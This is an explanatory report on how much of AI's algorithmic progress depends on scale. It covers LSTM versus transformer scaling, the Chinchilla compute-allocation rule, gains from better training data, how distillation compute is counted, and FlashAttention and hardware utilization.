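In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured the slopes by training three designs at many sizes: a modern transformer, a transformer close to the 2017 original, and an LSTM. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens of web text per parameter, so the runs took roughly 6 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6ND. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design and assumed a loss floor of 1.9 for all three.

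| Design | Fitted exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700× |
| Older-style transformer | 0.089 | 2,400× |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000× |

With a = 0.067 and b = 0.093, the gain grows as the 0.28 power of the LSTM's compute, so a tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. The gain rises to 29× at about 10^17 FLOP and, by extrapolation, to 77× at the scale of the original transformer, about 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

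The refinements to transformers after 2017 barely changed the slope. If the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, it raises their combined gain by only about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to the slope.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a likely reason for the LSTM's flatter curve. Their LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. An LSTM compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access each one directly. Kaplan and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues used only 128, so their experiments may understate the transformer's advantage on longer texts.

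### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The other scale-dependent change corrected a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, with compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as only C^0.27. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that both should grow at about the same rate, which means about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

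Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier result partly to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of the amount of data. They therefore evaluated models trained on less data partway through a long schedule, before the learning rate had come down, and measured a higher loss than a shorter schedule would have given. Kaplan and colleagues also used smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters.

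To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 percentage points higher than Gopher's score.

Kaplan's rule becomes more wasteful as compute grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that the best ratio stays close to 20 tokens per parameter because loss falls at nearly the same rate with more parameters as with more data. Under Kaplan's rule, the ratio falls by almost a factor of 3 with every tenfold increase in compute, so it moves further and further from the best value.

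Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of this error from the Chinchilla formula:

reducible loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With the best division of compute, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.154. Under Kaplan's rule, most of the reducible loss eventually comes from the shortage of data. The amount of data, D, grows only as C^0.27, so the reducible loss then falls as C^−(0.27 × 0.28), or C^−0.076. The saving from the new rule therefore grows as C^(1 − 0.076/0.154), or C^0.51, which is roughly the square root of compute. The saving is 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 46× at 10^25.

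Developers never followed Kaplan's rule that far, however. The last column below applies the same formula to models as their developers actually trained them.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute used, as a multiple of the least needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.9 |
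| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.2 |

At PaLM's compute budget, Kaplan's rule would have meant a model of about 2 trillion parameters trained on less than a tenth of a token per parameter. The new rule would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 26. The real PaLM wasted far less compute, so the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 1.75× at GPT-2's scale and 4× at PaLM's, is a better guide to what the new rule saved in practice.

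### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, and multiplied three gains:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Moving from an LSTM to a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule accounts for the 352×, and correcting the rule accounts for the 3.7×. The 2.6× covers the changes whose gain they treat as constant, mainly the later transformer refinements (1.33×) and mixtures of experts (2×). On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total.

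A gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1× a year. The researchers set out to explain a gain of 22,000×, which is 6.5 times larger. They suggest that the difference could come from better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations, or from an error in their exponents.

The total differs between versions of the paper and depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The first version gave 6,930×. The 352× is the gain for a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If an LSTM had that budget instead, the fitted curves would give a gain of about 230× for the new architecture and the corrected rule together, compared with about 1,300× in the published calculation. The total would fall to roughly 600×.

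The calculation also combines two scaling laws that do not match. In the Chinchilla formula, loss falls as C^−0.154, while the researchers' own transformers improved at a little over half that rate. The researchers attribute the difference to the tokenizer and the training text.

### The choice of reference algorithm

A yearly rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last but the same method. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary transformers.

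Both figures are correct. The 63% reflects only the widening gap between two old curves as compute increases, and the formula gives the same rate if compute grows about 3.5× a year. The 63% would drop to zero if compute budgets stopped growing, so it doesn't measure the rate of discovery.

Fixing the level of capability instead of the amount of compute removes this ambiguity, because each method then needs a definite amount of compute to reach that level. The gain still differs between levels, which may be one reason Erdil and Besiroglu found shorter halving times for harder targets in image classification.

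### How far can the curves be trusted?

The main weakness is how far the fitted curves are extrapolated. By those curves, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22, which is eight orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10^17 used for the largest LSTM in the experiments. For comparison, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with the same method and at most 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) less compute.

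Over such a wide range of compute, small errors in the slope greatly change the estimated total. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every version, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total.

Some evidence comes from closer to the time the transformer was introduced. Sanderson and colleagues compared the training compute of the original transformers with that of rival translation systems and estimated a gain of 20× to 50×. Hernandez and Brown's comparison with a 2014 translation model gave 61×. These figures are somewhat below the extrapolated 77×, but Sanderson and colleagues used the best rival systems of 2017, which should have been harder to beat than a plain LSTM.

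Poor tuning of the LSTM could also exaggerate the difference. The researchers checked some choices and found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than single-layer ones at every size, and that dropout, which earlier LSTM developers recommended, raised one model's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But they could not search all the settings at every scale, and better settings might narrow the gap, as happened with SGD.

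A redesigned recurrent network can compete with transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a modernised LSTM with a standard transformer in 672 training runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute, across almost five orders of magnitude of compute. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the compute for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the length, so an xLSTM can have more parameters for the same total compute. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. The design is too different from older LSTMs to show that those were badly tuned, but the result suggests that recurrence itself did not make the old LSTM's curve so flat.

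#### Older studies that found equal slopes

Two earlier studies found that changing the architecture shifts the curve of loss against data without changing its slope. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained LSTMs and another recurrent design, the recurrent highway network, on growing amounts of text. The loss fell with an exponent of almost exactly 0.066 for both. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, compared a translation transformer with a hybrid whose second half was an LSTM. An exponent of 0.285 fitted both. Their other fitted constants imply that the hybrid would need only about 8% more data to match the transformer, provided that data, not model size, is the limit.

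Neither result contradicts the new experiments, because both studies measured loss against the amount of data, not compute, and neither compared a pure LSTM with a transformer. Hestness and colleagues tested no transformers, and Bansal and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for very different architectures. The closest precedent supports a difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol's *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) as finding a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs on speech. Droppo and Elibol also found the same floor for both designs, which the derivation above assumes.

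#### Mixtures of experts

Forethought argues in its August 2026 notes that Gundlach and colleagues understate the role of scale because they treat the gain from mixtures of experts as a constant 2×. It cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. The gain is 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the reconstructed total to about 12,000×, more than half of the original 22,000×. But the larger gain is at the smaller amount of compute, so at least one of the estimates must be far off.

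Forethought thinks that the gain from reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale too, since a model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes. But it admits that nobody has measured this gain at different scales.

### What small developers gain

If most of the gain depends on scale, developers with small budgets have benefited much less than the leading companies from better algorithms. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress could be equivalent to only a 20× increase in compute. They estimate that hardware improved by 32× in ten years.

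Forethought makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of the paper. With actual compute growth, the gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400×, a halving time of about 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it was 155×, a halving time of about 13 months. Nearly all of the 155× came from replacing the LSTM, so a developer who already used transformers and stayed at 10^18 FLOP gained little from the other changes in this calculation.

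Large budgets may also help developers discover such methods. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the best ideas can look useless or even harmful in small tests, so companies with more compute are more likely to recognise them. Josephson reports that Tom Davidson, lead author of the study that introduced the compute-equivalent gain, disagrees. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of the best chips, far more than most outsiders can get. The LSTM experiments give both sides some support. The difference in slope was visible in models with under 30 million parameters, but only because the researchers trained models of many sizes.

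Forethought concludes that a government limit on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer than the usual rate of 3× a year implies, so there would be less need to restrict research as well. It also concludes that governments would probably fail if they tried to hold back algorithms while training runs kept growing, because the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes more obvious in larger runs.

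The case for a lasting limit is the weaker of the two because it is based on changes in architecture and in how compute is divided, whereas the 44× gain that Patel and Han measured with only 10^19 FLOP came mostly from better training data.

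## How much of the gain comes from better data?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better data, because they count any rise in capability that the growth in compute can't explain. Better data here means data from which a model learns more per token. The growth in compute already accounts for larger datasets, because training compute rises with the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND). Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects that better data may account for most of the measured progress.

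### Why loss cannot compare datasets

Loss is a good way to compare two architectures trained on the same text, but not two datasets. If researchers test each model on held-out text from its own dataset, the result depends on how predictable that text is. A model trained on repetitive advertisements would have a low loss but still be a poor model. If they test both models on the same text, they favour the model whose training text was more like it. Researchers therefore compare datasets by scoring the trained models on downstream tests, such as multiple-choice science questions.

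Estimates based on loss and estimates based on benchmarks can include very different amounts of the gain from better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measures loss on Wikipedia and news articles, and training on a dataset rich in mathematics or textbook-style explanations may hardly improve that loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly expects better data to improve performance on benchmarks and in practical uses, but probably not perplexity.

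In the formula fitted in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, nearly all the gain came from the data term, but this is weak evidence that better data caused it. The term measures how many tokens a model needs, which a better architecture can also reduce. Ho, who led the study, adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the gain to the parameter term instead.

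### Millidge's argument

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued that forecasters should separate data from algorithms. In his experience, few recent algorithmic changes have had a massive effect. The main exceptions he names are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training" (a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning), and both depend heavily on their datasets.

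Millidge's main example compares two open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic data (text generated by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. This suggests that better data helped, but Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so training on it took more compute. His other example, Microsoft's Phi series, avoids this problem because he compares models of the same size and compute.

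He thinks gains from data are easy to miss because developers improve their data and increase their compute at the same time. He expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's kind of data would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, but nobody has released such a model.

Millidge also points to the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data. Each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers. Some of the money pays doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers. Developers also buy practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as replicas of the Amazon and Airbnb websites. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. This spending shows that developers value data, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves.

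If Millidge is right, benchmarks may exaggerate the gain. He compares the rise in scores to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, because developers now choose data that closely matches the skills they test. Llama 2 probably still recalls obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3 does, though Millidge doesn't think this matters.

He called his case "theoretically just vibes" and proposed testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. He expected the datasets to account for most of the difference.

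### Seven recipes crossed with seven datasets

About a year later, Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind with their yearly recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger collection of web pages and keeps those that a classifier predicts will improve a model.

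Patel and Han trained models at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, all with the same tokenizer and context length. For each pairing of recipe and dataset, they varied model size to find the best balance between parameters and data. They could use held-out loss for this step because they were comparing only models trained on the same text. They compared datasets by their models' average score on ten benchmarks.

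| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× | 3.6 |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.9 |
| Product of the two | 44× | 1.9× | 5.5 |
| Both changed together | About 15× | 1.57× | 3.9 |

Patel and Han report that data contributed 3.24 times as much as model recipes, dividing a 12.0x gain from data by a 3.7x gain from recipes. But compute-equivalent gains multiply, so the contributions should be compared in doublings. Data accounts for 3.6 of the 5.5 doublings, or about two thirds.

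Multiplying the two gains to get 44× is valid only if they are independent. When Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with the 2025 pair, they found a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, so each improvement seems to help less once the other is in place. If the total is 15×, new data gives a 12× gain when introduced first but only about 4× when introduced after the new recipe. Data's share of the total, in doublings, is then 52% to 92%, with a midpoint of 72%, so data contributed more than model recipes in either order.

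Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variance in benchmark scores. But effects that add in benchmark scores don't necessarily multiply in compute. The 88% is also for all 49 combinations, so the newest recipe and dataset together could still gain less than expected. They trained each combination only once, so some of the other 12% is noise.

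The choice of tests matters here too. The Pile, an open dataset that mixes web text with scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Most of the ten benchmarks are multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and training on code or patents may do little to help a small model answer them. The Pile could have done better than OpenWebText on a programming benchmark.

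#### Would large models show the same split?

Patel and Han think better data may help large models less than small ones. Useless text does more harm to small models because they have little capacity. Developers of large models also need a huge amount of text, and strict filtering would leave so little that they would have to repeat it dozens of times. A larger dataset of lower average quality usually works better than that much repetition.

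However, the old dataset, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens. That is just enough for a run of 10^19 FLOP, which needs about 6 billion at 20 tokens per parameter. A run with GPT-3's compute would need about a trillion tokens, or more than 100 passes through OpenWebText. At that scale, the newer datasets would have a large advantage from size alone.

The experiment also understates the contribution of model research. Patel and Han argue that such research mainly helped by making large training runs possible at all, which small runs cannot show. They also tuned little besides the learning rate, and they say the true uncertainty in the gains from model recipes is larger than their error bars.

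Most of the seven datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The experiment therefore supports Millidge's claim about filtering, but it did not test expert-written or synthetic data. Filtering also has a limit, because the web is finite.

### Larger tests with DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM*, or DCLM (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), is a contest in which everyone uses the same training recipe and only the data varies. Its standard runs use between 2 × 10^19 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, so the largest uses about a thousand times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest run.

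Models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four older datasets, scored between 34.2 and 36.9 on a set of 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on DCLM-Baseline, a dataset the researchers built themselves, raised the score to 44.1. They made it by removing spam and duplicates from Common Crawl and then keeping the 10% of documents that a simple classifier rated highest. As examples of good text, they gave the classifier instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. In a test of the filter, the model scored 41.0 with these examples and 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia.

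A model that Li and colleagues trained on 280 billion tokens beat Meta's Llama 2 7B by 5 percentage points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute, and the two scored almost the same on the 22 tasks. A model they trained for longer came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute.

The comparison with Llama 3 overstates what the data contributed. Meta trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the compute-optimal amount, to make a small model as good as possible. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a larger model trained on less text would have reached the same loss with about half the compute. Correcting both models for this reduces the gain to about 4×, and some of that may come from differences in the training recipe.

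In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues interpret the DCLM results as a claimed 10× gain from the new dataset. They note that most older web datasets were within 3× of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. They therefore use 3× as an upper estimate of the gain from data up to 2023, but leave it out of their main total because they consider it too uncertain. This estimate is compatible with Patel and Han's 12×, which covers later datasets, if much of the gain came from the classifier-based filters that spread around 2024.

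Data's share of the gain also depends on the starting date. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a rough total gain of 76× for small models, and a 3× gain from data is only a quarter of the doublings in that total. Their total starts from the LSTM, so it includes the switch to transformers, whereas Patel and Han's oldest recipe was already a transformer.

DCLM ranked ten ways of preparing data at several model scales. The correlation with results for 7-billion-parameter models was 0.84 for models with about 400 million parameters and 0.98 for those with 2.8 billion. Datasets that do better in small experiments therefore tend to stay better as models grow, although the size of the gain could change.

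Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the improvement. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag, scores on both tests rose slightly. A subtler bias is still possible, because a classifier that selects for clear answers to questions may pick out text that resembles the tests. The models were also weaker at code and mathematics, which the researchers attribute to their focus on language understanding.

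### Counting the teacher's compute

Distillation and synthetic data can produce much larger gains than filtering, but part of the saving comes from leaving out compute. Both methods use an existing model, the teacher, to help train another. Ho points out that researchers usually count only the compute used to train the new model. With N_S and N_T for the parameters of student and teacher, and D_S and D_T for their training tokens, the full cost of distillation is roughly

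total compute = 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's training text to get its predictions, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a student model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens. Ordinary training would need 6 × 10^20 FLOP to match the student. These numbers are invented, but the four ways of counting come from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

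| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.2 × 10^20 | 5× |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 5.2 × 10^20 | 1.2× |
| Student's training and teacher's training | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.05× |
| All three | 1.25 × 10^22 | 0.05× |

Training the same student is five times as efficient as ordinary training if the teacher's compute is left out, but only one-twentieth as efficient if it is included. Each student saves 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, so if the developer stores the teacher's predictions and reuses them, the savings cover all of the teacher's compute after 26 students.

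Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher, a single distilled student always had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient if the teacher already existed or had other uses, but ordinary training caught up with enough compute. These results are for loss on web text, so they may not apply to students that learn reasoning from a teacher's worked solutions.

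DistilBERT, the standard historical example, shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. Epoch AI gives its training compute as 3% of BERT's. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh et al., 2019) reports training it on 8 GPUs for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours. The paper compares this with RoBERTa, which took 1,024 GPUs a day, or 24,576 GPU-hours. That gives 2.9%, but RoBERTa is a later model that Facebook trained for much longer than BERT, and the paper gives no figure for BERT itself. If the 3% comes from this comparison, BERT probably took well under thirty times as much compute as DistilBERT.

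Sanh and colleagues also transferred some of BERT's training to DistilBERT directly, by using every second layer of BERT as its starting weights. Starting from random weights instead lowered DistilBERT's average score on a set of language tests by 3.7 points, more than the 2.5-point gap between DistilBERT and BERT.

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), at Lenovo, claim a far larger gain. They report that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters was over 2,000 times as compute-efficient as training its ordinary counterpart, and that the distilled model matched or beat standard models ten times its size at reasoning. If the teacher model took more compute to train than the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, the factor of 2,000 can't include all of the teacher's training, because distillation would then take more compute in total than ordinary training. The figure is best read as the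 compute saved by someone who already has a strong teacher.

Generating synthetic data also takes compute that isn't counted in the training compute of the model that learns from it. A teacher model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it generates, so a trillion tokens take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly two thirds of GPT-3's training compute.

The most capable models may benefit from such hidden compute too. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. He considers distillation and synthetic data the strongest part of Millidge's case, but is not convinced they explain the highest estimates of progress.

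## Can algorithmic gains be separated from hardware gains?

Two training methods that need the same number of FLOP can take very different amounts of time, because chips do some operations much faster than others. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, can do 312 trillion 16-bit FLOP a second in matrix multiplications but only 19.5 trillion 32-bit FLOP a second in other arithmetic. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) therefore treats a FLOP outside matrix multiplication as taking 16 times as long as one inside it.

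Moving data can take longer than calculating with it. The A100 moves up to 2 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory, so it needs to do about 156 FLOP per byte to run at full speed. Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers takes one FLOP for every 6 bytes moved, so it runs at about 0.1% of full speed. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 1,365 FLOP per byte if each matrix is moved to or from memory only once, so memory doesn't slow it down.

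A FLOP count doesn't reflect improvements in how well software uses a chip, or show how much a method benefits from the chip it runs on.

### The hardware lottery

An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term, and its main example is the deep neural network. Researchers described convolutional networks in 1982 and had trained one with the modern method by 1989, but deep networks became widely accepted only about three decades after they were first proposed. Hooker largely blames CPUs, the general-purpose processors of the time, which handle instructions one after another and were badly suited to matrix multiplication. GPUs, originally developed for graphics and video games, do many simple operations in parallel. In 2012, Google researchers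 used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This is good evidence that GPUs made large convolutional networks practical to train, including AlexNet, trained on GPUs in 2012, but it is weaker evidence that hardware alone caused the delay. AlexNet also needed a very large set of labelled photographs, and Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 network improved greatly with newer training techniques. Hooker admits that nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

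The transformer is a more mixed case, because only part of its advantage over the LSTM depends on hardware. An LSTM processes text one token at a time, so a training passage of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 sequential steps. A transformer can process all 1,024 positions at once during training, using the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best. But it also needs less arithmetic than an LSTM to reach the same loss, which does not depend on the chip's speed. Beren Millidge adds in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) that more GPUs would not have made the LSTM competitive, because its training signal fades as it passes back through a long text.

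Hardware still influenced which designs researchers pursued. State-space models, a newer recurrent design, became practical to train because their inventors rewrote the recurrence in a form that chips can compute in parallel.

### FlashAttention

FlashAttention shows how software can save time without reducing arithmetic. In attention, the model compares each token's query with the key of every token it may use, which gives a score for each pair. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the tokens' values. For N tokens, the scores form an N × N table. With 1,024 tokens and 64 numbers per query, the table has 16 times as many entries as all the queries together.

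Standard software writes this table to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to calculate the weights, writes those and reads them again. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided this by working on small blocks:

1. Load a block of keys and values into the chip's small internal memory, which is about ten times as fast as main memory.
2. Load a block of queries and calculate their scores against those keys.
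3. For each query, update the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (o).
4. Repeat for the remaining blocks, without ever storing the full table.
5. When working out the parameter adjustments, calculate the scores again instead of reading them from memory.

With s for a score and v for the matching value, the update in step 3 is

m_new = max(m_old, largest s in the block)

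ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + Σ e^(s − m_new)

o_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × o_old + Σ e^(s − m_new) × v

and the output is o/ℓ after the last block. (This is the version in *FlashAttention-2*. The original divided by ℓ after every block.) Suppose the first block holds one score of 0 with a value of 10, and the second holds one score of ln 3 with a value of 2. After the first block, m = 0, ℓ = 1 and o = 10. After the second, ℓ = 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 and o = 10/3 + 2 = 16/3, so the output is 4. Ordinary softmax gives weights of 1/4 and 3/4, and the same answer.

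On an A100, with the dimensions of a medium-sized GPT-2, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention because of step 5. But it cut main-memory traffic from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4 and running time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. Attention became 5.7 times as fast, even though FlashAttention's compute-equivalent gain in FLOP was slightly below 1. Whole training runs sped up by less because attention is only part of the work. Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large 15% faster than the previous speed record, and GPT-2 up to 3 times as fast as widely used software did.

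Later versions adapted the method to new chips.

| Version | Chip | Speed-up of attention | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 2–4× over standard attention | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | About 2× over the original | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 1.5–2× over FlashAttention-2 | Up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1.1–1.3× over Nvidia's own library | Up to 71% |

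The last row comes from *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), which describes the latest version. The paper also reports a speed-up of up to 2.7× over an implementation in Triton, a general language for programming GPUs. Nvidia has since added many of the paper's techniques to its library, which now performs about as well as FlashAttention-4. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a further gain of 7.3% on average.

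These speed-ups are easy to count twice. At its best, attention ran at about 228 trillion FLOP a second on the A100 and 740 trillion on the H100, a 3.2-fold increase. Part of that gain came from software. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the older FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed. With the old software, the new chip was therefore only about 1.5 times as fast as the A100, and the new software supplied the other factor of 2.1. The chips' peak speed also rose 3.2-fold, so the whole gain could be credited to hardware, which would leave out the software's contribution. Multiplying the 3.2× rise in peak speed by the 2.1× from FlashAttention-3 would give nearly 7×, more than double the real gain.

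### The share of peak speed that training achieves

Developers report how well a training run uses its chips as model FLOPs utilization:

utilization = tokens per second × FLOP per token / peak FLOP per second

Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for attention, which grows with the length of the text. The count excludes arithmetic that the software repeats to save memory. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If it processes 1,000 tokens a second on each H100, whose 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP a second, utilization is 42%.

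| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100s | 21% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 32% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 2,240 A100s | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | About 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | About 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | About 32,000 H100s | 39% |

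The figures from GPT-3 to PaLM come from a comparison that Google published to promote the TPU, its own AI chip. Apart from GPT-3, the runs all fall between 30% and 55%, with no strong upward trend after 2022.

Flat utilization means that better use of chips cannot have made training ten times as fast on top of the rise in peak speed, and at 40% utilization at most a factor of 2.5 remains. But without new software, utilization would probably have fallen, as it did when FlashAttention-2 moved to the H100. Between Megatron-Turing NLG and Llama 3.1, the useful work done by each chip rose from about 94 trillion FLOP a second to about 400 trillion, while the number of chips grew sevenfold. More chips spend more time exchanging data, and memory has not sped up as much as arithmetic. No developer has published what 2019 software would achieve on a modern cluster, so the size of the gain from new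 software is unknown.

The figures are also not strictly comparable, because the peak depends on the number format. Meta trained Llama 4 with 8-bit arithmetic, and the H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so the 39% figure would be about 20% if measured against the 8-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) likewise divides the speed of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak, and notes that the result measures effective speed, not how fully the 4-bit units are used.

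Higher utilization is not always better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including slow periods after restarts, counting only the parameters that the model activates for each token. A model that activates only some of its parameters for each token may use its chips less fully than one that activates them all and still learn more per dollar.

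### Models designed for chips, and chips for models

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. Slow links can badly hurt the performance of a mixture-of-experts model, because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts. DeepSeek limited how many machines each token could reach and scheduled the transfers to happen during other calculations.

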